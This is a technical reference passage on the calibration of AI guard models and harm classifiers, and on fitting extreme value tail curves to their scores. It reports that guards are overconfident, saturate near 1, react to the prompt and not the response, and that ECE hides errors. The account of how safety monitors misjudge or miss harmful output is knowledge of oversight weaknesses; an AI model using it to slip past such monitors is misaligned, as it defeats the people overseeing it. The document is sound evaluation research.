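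Disagreement among annotators adds to the problem. The Civil Comments labels record what fraction of people objected to a text, but many other datasets keep only a single verdict. If that verdict is a majority vote, a text that six in ten people call harmful gets the same label as a text that all ten call harmful, and a classifier that learns the labels perfectly will score both close to 1.

Calibration tests may leave out contested texts. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared moderation models on seven benchmarks, including ToxiGen, whose statements people rated for toxicity from 1 to 5. Hu excluded the statements rated 3. This makes sense for a test that requires right and wrong answers, but it probably makes the models look better calibrated than they would on everything people write.

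Some high scores do not reflect the content being graded. Liu and colleagues gave guard models a prompt that consisted only of the word "unsafe". Aegis-Guard-Defensive gave it a 90.5% probability of being unsafe, and Llama-Guard gave it 81.8%. They also had Llama-Guard3 grade responses that consisted of a single space. The average harm score for these blank responses was 0.37 after harmless prompts and 0.84 after harmful ones.

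*Safety Reconstructed* found a similar effect with real text. It paired 250 safe responses with a harmless prompt and then with a harmful one. Qwen3Guard flagged the same responses 42 percentage points more often when the prompt was harmful. An evaluator who selects the highest-scoring responses may therefore be selecting for the most harmful prompts rather than the most harmful responses.

### Nine guard models in 2024

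Liu and colleagues' study, first posted in 2024, measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models. All nine could grade responses, and six could also grade prompts. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge), and the highest averages were about 28% on both tasks. ECE varied even more across individual benchmarks, with WildGuard's ranging from 4.4% on one set of prompts to 33.8% on another.

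According to the study's appendix, six guards were overconfident, but MD-Judge and the two Aegis guards were not.

On a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, WildGuard had the highest F1 score of all the guards, 92.8%, but an ECE of 34.9%. At least 21.5 of those 34.9 points must have come from correct verdicts that WildGuard gave with too little confidence. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, because even a guard that is always 100% confident overstates its accuracy by exactly that share.

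Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence because it uses only the size of each gap between predicted and observed rates. The direction matters for a tail forecast because overconfidence can fill the tail with harmless texts, while underconfidence can keep harmful ones out of it.

Calibration also depended on which model had written the responses. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% for Qwen's responses and 37.3% for Koala's. Some of this spread is probably noise, because each group had only 33 to 69 responses and small samples inflate ECE (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025). Even so, evaluators should not assume that a guard is as well calibrated on a new model's outputs as on those of older models.

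### What recalibration can repair

Liu and colleagues tried several ways of correcting the scores without retraining the guards. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T, which the evaluator chooses using labelled texts. A T above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5. Contextual calibration needs no labelled texts. The evaluator has the guard score a blank text and subtracts the resulting logit from every other logit, assuming that an unbiased guard would score a blank text 0.5.

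The table shows some of the results, with ECE in per cent. The last two rows are for the jailbreak set, and the others are averages over the ordinary benchmarks.

| Guard and task | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard, prompts | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 |
| HarmBench-Mistral, responses | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 |
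| MD-Judge, responses | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |
| Llama-Guard3, responses to jailbreaks | 20.8 | 8.8 | 33.2 |
| WildGuard, jailbreak prompts | 34.9 | 34.3 | 26.2 |

Contextual calibration tended to help with prompts, and temperature scaling tended to help with responses. Most improvements were small, though, and some guards got worse. One reason may be that Liu and colleagues chose each guard's temperature on a single benchmark and applied it to the others. A temperature chosen on 100 examples from the same source as the test data worked better.

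The corrections are crude. For example, WildGuard rates a blank prompt as 99.5% safe, a harm logit of −5.3, so contextual calibration adds 5.3 to all its logits and turns a harm score of 0.05 into 0.91. This made WildGuard much worse on the ordinary benchmarks but helped on the jailbreaks, as one would expect if its scores for them had been too low.

Temperature scaling cannot correct the top bin in the example. A score of 0.97 has a logit of 3.5, and dividing that by any positive T leaves it positive, so the score stays above 0.5, while the true harm rate in the bin is 40%. Temperature scaling also preserves the order of the outputs, so the top 100 still include the same 60 harmless ones. If the evaluator fits the tail to logits, temperature scaling divides the fitted scale σ by T and leaves the shape ξ unchanged.

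Hu's results show how much temperature scaling can improve ECE without changing the ranking. For six general-purpose language models acting as moderators, the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but the models still misclassified the same texts. At T = 9, a score of 0.9999 becomes 0.74.

### Guard models in 2025 and 2026

Some newer guards have much lower average errors, although the studies use different test sets. Na reports an ECE of 4.3% for ResponseGuard, and 1.5% after temperature scaling. *Safety Reconstructed* introduces LLaDA-Guard, which averaged 8.75% over seven datasets, the lowest of 13 guards. Llama Guard 3 had 9.5%, WildGuard 10.9% and the largest Qwen3Guard 13.8%.

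Unlike guards that write a verdict, LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can restore them, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods is the logit of its score. Since the evidence comes from words throughout the text, a single alarming phrase should have less influence. When the researchers revealed prompts a little at a time, other guards often jumped from a low score to near certainty at a phrase such as "credit card details", while LLaDA-Guard's score changed more smoothly.

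The classifier is not well calibrated on every dataset. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 15.1% on PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as "how to kill a mosquito". The smallest Granite Guardian model had an ECE of 65.4% on the same collection. Prompts like these could fill the highest scores with false alarms.

*Safety Reconstructed* also reports the overconfident error rate, which is the share of all test examples that a guard misclassifies with more than 90% confidence. This metric is closer to what a tail forecast needs. LLaDA-Guard's rate is low, and Qwen3Guard's is substantially higher even though it is the best of the 13 guards at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones.

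The silent failure rate in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) is a similar metric with a different denominator. It is the share of a classifier's errors that it makes with at least 80% confidence. If a guard misjudges 100 of 1,000 texts and is more than 90% confident in 30 of those errors, its overconfident error rate is 3% and its silent failure rate is at least 30%.

Both metrics count a harmful text scored 0.02 the same as a harmless text scored 0.98, but only the harmless text ends up in a tail fit. The overconfident error rate also shares ECE's main weakness, since the 60 harmless outputs in the example's top bin would add at most 0.06 percentage points to it.

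ECE can miss errors made with extreme confidence, which average log loss shows more clearly. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have nearly the same ECE, 12.7% and 12.6%, but their average log losses are 1.69 and 0.50. A wrong verdict has a log loss of 2.3 at 90% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%, so Llama Guard 4 probably made more errors with extreme confidence. The log loss doesn't show whether these errors were false alarms or missed harms.

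A low average ECE also depends on familiar test material. Pham and colleagues tested six public guards on three benchmarks of agent logs and user-written safety rules, and every guard had an ECE above 30% on at least one of them. The smallest Qwen3Guard model had an ECE of 2.1% to 9.3% on standard tests, but 39.5% to 49.2% on these benchmarks. Even on a standard test, ECE depends on the set-up. For the same small model on BeaverTails, Pham and colleagues report 2.1%, while *Safety Reconstructed*, which ran it in a stricter mode, reports 10.5%.

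*CorrectGuard* (2026) uses separate models to estimate whether a guard model's verdict is right, because the guard's own confidence is unreliable. These models ranked verdicts well, but their lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on unfamiliar datasets was 20.6%.

Hu's study is the clearest example of an average hiding a large calibration error. Llama-3.1-8B, used as a moderator, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.0% on harmful texts and 73.0% on harmless ones. The overall ECE was 36.8% because the benchmark had about equal numbers of both. Nearly all of a deployed model's outputs are harmless, so the 73.0% figure would be a better guide to the moderator's calibration in deployment.

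### Tail calibration

Weather forecasters face the same problem and have a stricter standard for it, called tail calibration. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) defines this standard for forecasts of a quantity Y, such as tomorrow's rainfall. A forecast is a distribution F, where F(y) is the predicted probability that Y will be no more than y. The definition has two conditions for a high threshold t.

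The occurrence condition says that Y should exceed the threshold as often as the forecasts predict:

P(Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)] → 1.

The severity condition is about how far Y goes beyond the threshold. Whenever Y exceeds t, the forecaster calculates

Z = (F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

which is the position of the actual value among the values above t that the forecast considered possible. A Z of 0.9 means that the forecast gave only a 10% chance of a larger value, given that Y exceeded t. Over many exceedances, Z should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both conditions have to hold in the limit as t approaches the highest possible value of Y.

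The conditions correspond to the two parts of a tail fit, which are the share of values above the threshold and the curve for the exceedances. Allen and colleagues assume that the occurrence condition holds and that the exceedances of both the outcomes and the forecasts approach generalized Pareto curves. They prove that, under some further technical assumptions, a forecast is then tail calibrated if and only if its curve has the right ξ and, in the limit, the right σ.

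Forecasters usually check calibration by testing whether F(Y) is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over all forecasts. Allen and colleagues show that passing this test does not imply tail calibration. In one of their examples, Y is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the forecaster tosses a coin each time to predict a uniform distribution either from 0 to 2 or from −1 to 1. With the first forecast, F(Y) = Y/2 is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. With the second, F(Y) = (Y + 1)/2 is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Each forecast is used half the time, so F(Y) is spread evenly between 0 and 1 overall and the forecaster passes the test.

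At the highest values of Y, the errors no longer cancel. Y exceeds 0.9 in 10% of cases, but the forecasts give this event a probability of either 55% or 5%, for an average of 30%. Y exceeds 0.99 in 1% of cases, but the average forecast probability is 25.5%.

The same thing happens with real forecasts. Allen and colleagues tested 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations. A statistical correction based on a logistic distribution made the forecasts considerably more reliable overall but left them badly miscalibrated for heavy rain. A correction based on an extreme value distribution did well both overall and for heavy rain, yet the logistic version still scored about 1% better on a standard measure of accuracy.

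This reflects a general limit of proper scoring rules, which are scores that a forecaster optimises on average by reporting the true probabilities. Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that, for any such rule, some forecast with the wrong tail comes arbitrarily close to the best possible score. Allen and colleagues show that using several scoring rules together does not remove this limit.

Tail calibration is implied by a stronger form of ordinary calibration, in which outcomes follow a particular distribution whenever the forecaster issues it. For a classifier, the equivalent is exact calibration at every score, which a low ECE does not guarantee.

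### What carries over to a harm label

The occurrence condition applies to harm scores with little change. Once a threshold is fixed, heavy rain either occurs or doesn't, and a forecast gives its probability. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) uses this pair of a predicted probability and a label of 0 or 1. A harm score and a harm label have the same form.

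Allen and colleagues check occurrence by dividing the number of events by the sum of the predicted probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) uses the same ratio to test AI weather models on extreme heat. For the top bin in the example, the ratio is 40/97, or 0.41, so the scores predict more than twice the actual harm. With 100 labels, the 95% interval for the harm rate runs from about 30% to 50%, which rules out 97%.

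The evaluator has to calculate this ratio separately for the top scores. Over all 100,000 outputs, the scores might predict 3,000 harmful texts when there are 2,943, and the ratio would be 0.98 even if the top scores were wrong. An evaluator with a tail fit selects extreme cases by their scores, while weather forecasters select them by what happened. Allen and colleagues' method can check groups of forecasts separately, so it is natural to use it on outputs grouped by score.

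The severity condition has no counterpart for a yes-or-no label. Rainfall of 20 mm exceeds a 15 mm threshold by 5 mm, but a harm label records no such amount. Allen and colleagues prove that tail calibration is impossible if the outcome has a positive probability of equalling its maximum. A harm label equals its maximum, 1, whenever an output is harmful.

An evaluator could still apply both conditions by forecasting the score itself, then using fresh outputs to check whether the tail fit correctly predicts how often scores pass a threshold and by how much. Even if the predictions were perfect, the highest-scoring texts could still be harmless. To test a forecast of severity, people would have to grade the outputs on a scale fine enough to separate bad from worse, and the forecast would have to be about those grades.

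## What goes wrong when a tail curve is fitted to harm scores?

The shape parameter ξ should describe how quickly extreme outputs become rarer, but when fitted to harm scores, it may mostly describe how the classifier compresses its output into the interval between 0 and 1. Zhou fitted tails to the toxicity scores of four language models and found extremely heavy tails at one fitting threshold. At a higher threshold, the tail for one of these models had a finite upper limit. Converting the scores to logits removed both results.

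### Zhou's experiment

Zhou tested whether ξ could distinguish models that have nearly equal mean scores and tail averages.

The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters. Each wrote one completion for each of 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Detoxify scored the completions without the prompts. Before these runs, Zhou fixed five checks that any pair of models had to pass:

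- The two models have nearly equal mean scores. On the logit scale, the 95% interval for the difference has to lie within 0.10 of zero.
- Their tail averages over the worst tenth of outputs are nearly equal too, with a tolerance of 0.20.
- Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
- The fitted curve matches the exceedances, according to the Anderson–Darling test, a standard test of fit.
- The estimate of ξ moves by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentiles.

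A pair that passed all five would count as a success if the 95% intervals for ξ did not overlap and the two estimates differed by more than 0.10. Fixing such rules early helps because an analyst who can choose the scale, sample size and threshold afterwards has many chances to find a difference.

No pair succeeded. The ways in which pairs nearly did are more instructive than the verdict.

### Very different texts with the same score

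Saturation means that very different texts get nearly identical scores close to 1. Zhou gives three examples, all written by Mistral-Nemo and scored by Detoxify. A text in which a character laughs and swears that this is not a live TV show but a murder, and his last, scored 0.9956. A football fan's rant cursing a club that has lost the cup final, the promotion match and the derby scored 0.9951. A description of two passengers shouting obscenities in an argument with a driver scored 0.9978.

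All three texts repeat the same swear word, which may well be what the classifier reacted to. Their scores could differ only slightly, because a score of 0.995 has a logit of 5.3, and every higher logit, whether 6 or 60, gives a score between 0.995 and 1.

The overconfident guard models that Liu and colleagues tested have the same problem as Detoxify, with scores that cluster towards the ends of the scale.

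### A heavy tail and a hard stop

The table shows Zhou's estimates for raw scores above the 95th percentile and for logits above the 99th. A p-value below 0.05 means the test rejected the fit.

| Model | ξ, raw scores | p-value | ξ, logits | 95% interval, logits | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.080 | −0.004 | −0.13 to 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | 0.020 | −0.06 | −0.23 to 0.05 | 0.27 |
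| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.004 | −0.10 | −0.22 to −0.01 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | 0.002 | −0.18 | −0.27 to −0.09 | 0.25 |

The raw-score estimates cannot be literally correct, because a generalized Pareto tail with ξ of 1 or more has an infinite mean, while no score can exceed 1. The goodness-of-fit test rejected three of the four curves but did not reject Qwen's.

When Zhou raised the threshold for Mistral-Nemo's raw scores to the 99th percentile, the estimate of ξ went from 1.21 to −1.01, with an interval from −1.20 to −0.75. A ξ of −1 describes a flat distribution, in which every score between the threshold and the end of the tail is equally likely. An evaluator would expect almost unlimited extremes from this model based on the first estimate, but would conclude from the second that its worst output had already occurred.

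### Why the sign flips

Zhou attributes both results to the ceiling at 1, and sketches a proof that outputs piled up at the ceiling push the estimate towards −1. This pile-up explains the estimate of −1.01 but not the heavy tails at the 95th percentile, where the threshold is far below the ceiling. In Zhou's pilot, the worst tenth of Qwen's outputs averaged 0.021, so the 95th percentile cannot have been much above 0.04. The following derivation, which is original to this reference, accounts for both signs.

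Suppose that the logits have an exponential tail with rate λ. The probability that an output's logit exceeds a high level ℓ is then

P(L > ℓ) = C · e^(−λℓ),

where C is a constant. A score s has the logit log(s/(1 − s)), and substituting this for ℓ gives

P(S > s) = C · ((1 − s)/s)^λ.

If s is far below 1, then 1 − s is close to 1 and the probability is about C · s^(−λ), which is a heavy (Pareto) tail with shape ξ = 1/λ. If s is close to 1, the probability is about C · (1 − s)^λ, which falls to zero at s = 1, so the tail is bounded and ξ = −1/λ. The evaluator has changed only the threshold, not the model or its outputs.

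The shape changes gradually in between. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, give a formula for the shape at a finite threshold. It uses the reciprocal hazard r(u), which is the probability of exceeding u divided by the probability density at u, and the shape is the slope of r. For the scores above, r(u) = u(1 − u)/λ, so

ξ(u) = (1 − 2u)/λ.

| Fitting threshold u (a score) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
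|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ξ(u) for λ = 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.98 |
| ξ(u) for λ = 0.6 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 0 | −1.33 | −1.63 |

The sign of ξ changes at a score of 0.5 whatever λ is. In theory only the limit at u = 1 matters, where ξ is negative, but an evaluator always works at a lower threshold. According to *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020), fitted shapes tend to be closer to the value of ξ at that threshold than to the limit, and the value being estimated changes as the threshold rises.

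In an invented example, λ = 1 and 5% of outputs score above a threshold of 0.02. A generalized Pareto curve that matches the scores just above the threshold has ξ = 0.96 and σ = 0.0196. This curve predicts that about one output in 1,150 will score above 1. It also predicts that one output in a million will score above about 660, but the correct score for that frequency is 0.999.

The curve's prediction of a toxicity score of 660 is so clearly wrong that nobody would publish it. The same curve also predicts that about 880 outputs per million will score above 0.99, which looks reasonable, but the correct number is 10.

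### How well the derivation matches the estimates

At the 95th percentile, where the thresholds are low, all four estimates are positive, which agrees with the formula. If each estimate were exactly 1/λ, the four rates would range from 0.83 for Mistral-Nemo to 1.10. A rate of 0.83 gives a limit of −1.21 near the ceiling, which is at the edge of Zhou's interval for the 99th percentile.

This comparison is too simple, because most of Mistral-Nemo's top 1% of scores are not near the ceiling. Zhou reports that 14% of them are above 0.9 and 9% are above 0.95. The fit therefore covers a long stretch of the scale over which the tail's shape keeps changing.

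Those two percentages allow a better check. Scores of 0.9 and 0.95 correspond to odds of 9 and 19, so under the exponential model the number of outputs above 0.95 should be (9/19)^λ times the number above 0.9. Setting that factor to 9/14 gives λ ≈ 0.6. The 99th percentile score should then be about 0.25 and the 95th about 0.02. For scores that follow this model exactly, the best-fitting generalized Pareto curve has a ξ of roughly 0.9 above the lower threshold and −0.9 above the higher one, compared with the 1.21 and −1.01 that Zhou found.

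The match is reasonable for a rate that depends on about 40 outputs. However, the formula gives a shape of 0.8 at a score of 0.25, while the fit gives −0.9. They differ because the formula describes scores just above the threshold, while the fit covers all scores up to 1, including the cluster near 1.

Two points from Belzile and Davison also give reason to distrust the ξ estimate of −1.01. The usual normal approximation for the errors of ξ holds only when ξ is above −1/2. The likelihood, which the fitting program tries to maximise, also grows without bound as the curve's endpoint approaches the largest observation, so an estimate close to −1 may partly reflect where the program stopped searching.

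### What the logit transform repairs

The logit removes the ceiling, and on that scale all four fits at the 99th percentile passed the test. The estimates of ξ dropped to between about 0 and −0.18. Zhou concludes that the true tails are light, with ξ near 0, and recommends the logit scale for classifiers that return probabilities. This is good advice for evaluators who fit tails to such scores, although Zhou does not claim the logit is the only suitable transform or the best one. The double logarithm that some forecasters use for elicitation probabilities also removes the ceiling.

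Whether the logits have an exponential tail is less clear. Belzile and Davison note that exceedances of a normal distribution approach an exponential tail so slowly that, in practice, fits to normal data give a negative ξ. Their slope formula gives −0.13 at the 99th percentile of any normal distribution. All four of Zhou's intervals contain −0.13, but only two contain 0. The tail of Zhou's logits may therefore be closer to normal than to exponential, and no test on 300 exceedances is likely to distinguish the two.

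The distinction greatly affects forecasts. For example, a model's logits might follow a normal distribution with mean −6 and standard deviation 2. An evaluator who knows the shape and scale at the 99th percentile exactly might want to predict how many outputs per billion will have a logit above 5, which is a score of 0.993.

| Method | Logit exceeded once in a billion | Outputs above 5 per billion |
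|---|---|---|
| Generalized Pareto, ξ = −0.13 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Exponential tail, ξ = 0 | 10.7 | about 2,100 |
| The actual normal distribution | 6.0 | 19 |

The generalized Pareto curve ends at a logit of 4.6, so it rules out higher-scoring outputs that do occur. The exponential curve predicts about a hundred times too many of them. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) report in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that forecasts assuming an exponential tail tend to be too high when the real tail is lighter and too low when it is heavier.

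Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010) found the same dependence on scale in North Sea wave heights, in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*. Engineers who design offshore platforms care about both the height of waves and their drag force, which is proportional to the height squared. The estimated ξ was −0.12 for the heights, which implies that waves have a maximum height, and 0.11 for the squared heights, which implies that there is no maximum. Both 95% intervals excluded zero. The wave height expected to be exceeded once in a hundred years was 14.7 metres in the first analysis and 16.3 metres in the second.

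Those two answers describe the same waves, and the gap between them widens for longer periods. Wadsworth and colleagues therefore estimate the scale together with the tail, using a family of power transforms, so that the forecast includes the uncertainty about the scale. Zhou's protocol has no comparable step and switches from one fixed scale to another. A forecast for a billion outputs extrapolates much further than a forecast of hundred-year wave height, so the choice of scale should matter more.

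A negative ξ sometimes reflects a real upper limit. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) fits a tail curve to cosine similarities, which measure how alike two items look to a neural network and cannot exceed 1. The estimate of ξ was −0.39, and the bounded curve followed the data closely, while an exponential curve assigned some probability to values above 1. That limit is real if the similarity itself is the quantity of interest. A harm classifier's maximum score, however, comes from its scale and does not limit how harmful an output can be.

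For ResponseGuard, whose logits cannot exceed 10, the scores will saturate at the top even after the transform.

### What the transform leaves alone

Taking the logit preserves the order of the scores. The logits of Zhou's three examples are about 5.4 for the murder, 5.3 for the football rant and 6.1 for the quarrel. The quarrel is therefore further into the tail than the murder, though few people would call it more harmful. The transform spreads out differences in the classifier's certainty but cannot turn them into differences in severity. A tail curve fitted to these logits could pass every statistical check and still forecast how often the model will quote people swearing rather than the frequency of severe harm.

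A tail curve can fit badly even when the score is unbounded. Zhou rescored the same completions by their average negative log-likelihood per token under Qwen2.5-3B. This score has no upper limit and rises as the text becomes less probable. The Anderson–Darling test rejected the curve for every model at the 95th, 97th and 99th percentiles, and the estimates of ξ at the 95th ranged from −0.35 to 0.13.

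The ceiling cannot be the cause here. Zhou suspects that the top-scoring texts are of different kinds, since the examples include JavaScript in the middle of a sentence and stilted instructions about font colours. A single curve may not fit such a mixture. The experiment also provides little evidence about harm classifiers, because the second score measures how strange a text is. Zhou's evidence on harm scores therefore comes from one classifier and one set of prompts, and those prompts are sentence openings rather than the questions and tasks people give a chatbot.

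### Choosing the fitting threshold

Every tail fit needs a fitting threshold u, and there is no good place to set it. A low u biases the curve towards the pattern of ordinary outputs, while a high u leaves few exceedances (scores above u) and makes the estimate noisy. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing u, and note that analysts often ignore the uncertainty from this choice once they have made it. Always taking the top 5% does not solve the problem, because the theory requires the fraction to shrink as the sample grows, so that the exceedances become both more numerous and more extreme.

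The sampling error in ξ is easy to underestimate. Before the main study, Zhou ran a pilot with 2,000 prompts to see whether adding random noise to the vectors that represent Qwen2.5-3B's input words would change the tail of its scores. On the raw scores, ξ rose from 0.69 without noise to 0.97 with a moderate amount, and all the pilot's fits passed the Anderson–Darling test comfortably. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, and the difference had shrunk from 0.28 to 0.009.

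The standard errors would have shown that the apparent effect might be noise. Each pilot fit had only 100 exceedances, so the formula (1 + ξ)/√n gives standard errors of 0.17 and 0.20 for the two estimates and 0.26 for their difference, which is about the size of the apparent effect.

Zhou turns the same formula into a minimum sample size. To detect a difference Δ between two models with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

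n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

exceedances. For ξ near 0 this is 15.7/Δ². A difference of 0.10 requires about 1,570 exceedances, or 31,400 prompts if the evaluator keeps the top 5%. A difference of 0.05 requires four times as many. So does a ξ near 1, which means that the pilot's raw scores would have needed around 6,000 exceedances to reveal a difference of 0.10.

These numbers are minimums, because Zhou's rule for success is stricter than the test behind the formula. In simulations with 1,500 exceedances per model, a true difference of 0.15 met the rule in 90% of trials. A true difference of exactly 0.10 met it in fewer than half, since about half of the estimates fall below the required 0.10 by chance. When there was no difference, the rule was still met in at most 4% of trials.

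### The success at the 97th percentile

After switching to logits, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. In one comparison, at the 97th percentile, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B had similar means and tail averages, both curves fitted, and the estimates of ξ differed by 0.139 with intervals that did not overlap. Reporting only this threshold would have given a positive result.

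Qwen's estimate of 0.008 at the 97th percentile failed the stability check, which permits a change of at most 0.05 at either neighbouring threshold. Zhou reports that the estimate moved by more than this at both the 95th and the 99th. But the published value at the 99th is −0.004, a change of only 0.012, so the failure must have come from the 95th alone. Over a wider scan of thresholds, Qwen's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.17, larger than the supposed difference between the models.

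Stability is also an imperfect test. Belzile and Davison warn that estimates at neighbouring thresholds come from overlapping samples, so they can look steady even when they are all wrong. They add that a steady ξ does not guarantee that the curve fits. The shape can also drift slowly, as it does for normal data, with no single change large enough to cause concern.

In their main example, 139 summers of rainfall in Padua, the fitted ξ varied a good deal with the threshold, but the forecast of the once-in-a-hundred-years rainfall barely changed. An unstable ξ need not ruin a forecast, because the scale σ can compensate for it within the range of the data. The Padua forecast was within that range, since a hundred years is less than the length of the record. An evaluator who extrapolates from 30,000 outputs to a billion goes far beyond the data and can't rely on σ to compensate.

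Zhou based the final verdict on the 99th percentile, the only one of the five thresholds at which all four models passed the checks for fit and stability. Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, again, were similar enough in mean and tail average to compare. Their estimates differed by 0.095, just short of the required 0.10, and their intervals overlapped.

This is weaker evidence against a difference than it may seem. The top 1% of 30,000 outputs is about 300 exceedances, fewer than the 500 required for Zhou's own third check. By the sample-size formula, 300 exceedances are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more. The stability check was also incomplete, because there are no data two percentiles above the 99th to compare with. Zhou acknowledges changing the scale and the threshold after seeing the data, and interprets the result as the absence of a detectable effect in one pair.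 The study gives good reasons to doubt a reported difference in ξ, but it does not establish that all language models have the same tail.

### Rounding

Rounding can also saturate scores after the classifier has computed them. Many language models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory by keeping only eight significant binary digits. The largest bfloat16 number below 1 is 255/256, or 0.9961, which has a logit of about 5.5. The next one down has a logit of 4.8. Any score above about 0.998 rounds to exactly 1, which has an infinite logit.

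In this format, all three of Zhou's examples would have the score 255/256. A forecaster who converts scores like these to logits will get widely spaced values, followed by a gap and some infinities. If the forecaster replaces the infinities with a large number, the fit will depend on which number they choose.

Rounding the scores has the same effect, and the logit transform cannot recover the lost digits. The highest finite logit is 4.6 if a service reports scores to two decimals and 9.2 if it reports four.

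An evaluator who controls the classifier can easily prevent this. With a guard model, the evaluator can save the difference between the raw values for "unsafe" and "safe" without computing the probability. In bfloat16, raw values between 4 and 8 are 1/32 apart, so some scores tie, but there is no ceiling. Storing the probability of "safe" instead of "unsafe" also helps, because floating-point numbers are much more closely spaced near 0 than near 1.

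Ties alone are manageable. Hitz, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017), in *Discrete Extremes*, developed versions of the generalized Pareto curve for whole-number data such as tornado counts. In their simulations, these versions did better than the ordinary curve when the data contained many ties and about equally well otherwise. Rounding to intervals matters least for an exponential tail, since such a tail thins out at the same rate throughout an interval. For any other shape, rounding biases the estimate of ξ, according to *Intensity-Based Estimation of Extreme Value Models for Highly Censored Data* (2026), which proposes a correction. The correction can deal with coarse values below the ceiling, but once different outputs share the top value, their scores contain no information it can use to tell them apart.

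### Judges with a few grades

A more basic problem is that many judges give only a handful of grades. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) lists some that answer yes or no, some that rate responses from 1 to 10, and some with five levels. The StrongREJECT judge is typical, with five grades from 0 to 1.

If an evaluator fits a tail curve to StrongREJECT grades with a threshold of 0.5, every exceedance is either 0.25 or 0.5, depending on whether the grade was 0.75 or 1. The data therefore provide only one number, the split between the two values, but the curve has two parameters. Raising the threshold to 0.75 leaves only one possible value. The theorem behind tail fitting describes what happens as the threshold approaches the top of the range, but there are no grades between 0.75 and 1. The discrete curves of Hitz and colleagues don't help, because they assume the values have no upper limit.

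A finer scale does not help much. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reproduces a judge prompt that uses a rating scale from 1 to 5 with one decimal place. That allows 41 values, but only ten are above 4.

The judge's probabilities contain more detail than its answer. A judge that writes "4" may have given 4 a probability of 60% and 5 a probability of 30%. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses all these probabilities to calculate an average grade, which can take any value between the lowest grade and the highest. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that such averages outperform single grades, partly because single grades often produce ties. The advantage is smaller for judges that write out their reasoning before they grade, because they often put nearly all the probability on one grade, and the average is then close to that grade.

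The average grade causes the same problem for a tail fit as the bounded score, because it cannot exceed the top grade and the most harmful responses cluster just below it. It also mixes the judge's certainty with the severity of the harm. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 and one that splits it equally between 1 and 5 both produce an average of 3. Near the top, a response that averages 4.99 differs from one that averages 4.95 mainly in how much probability the judge puts on a 5. Both responses might be mild examples of a 5, or one might be far worse than anything the rubric's author had in mind.

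## Which score should count as harm?

A tail fit forecasts how often scores will pass any given level. To turn it into a forecast of harm, an evaluator has to pick the score at which an output counts as harmful. The choice of this harm cut-off, τ, can change the forecast a hundredfold or more. Yet many of the cut-offs in use were chosen for other purposes, such as deciding which comments a newspaper's moderators should read.

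### How much the cut-off matters

The fitting threshold u determines which test scores are used to fit the curve. It has to be low enough for several hundred test outputs to exceed it, and if the curve fits well, moving u a little should barely change the forecast. Moving the harm threshold τ should change the forecast, because τ determines which scores count as harm. τ can be far above every score in the test. Scores alone can help an evaluator choose u but not τ, since they don't show which texts are harmful.

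Suppose again that the logits have an exponential tail with rate λ, which is close to what Zhou found for Detoxify. As before, the share of outputs that score above τ is

P(S > τ) = C · ((1 − τ)/τ)^λ.

At τ = 0.5 the fraction (1 − τ)/τ equals 1, so the forecast is C. At 0.9 the fraction is 1/9, and at 0.99 it is 1/99. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 divides the forecast by 9^λ, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 divides it by 99^λ. These factors are 9 and 99 for λ = 1, and 81 and 9,801 for λ = 2.

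*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 4.2% of GPT-2's outputs scored above 0.5 for toxicity. The table shows how many outputs per million would count as harmful at other cut-offs if the tail were exponential from 0.5 upwards. The column for λ = 0.6 uses the rate that Mistral-Nemo's top scores imply.

| Harm cut-off τ | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
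| 0.5 | 42,000 | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| 0.7 | 25,300 | 18,000 | 7,700 |
| 0.9 | 11,200 | 4,700 | 520 |
| 0.99 | 2,700 | 420 | 4 |

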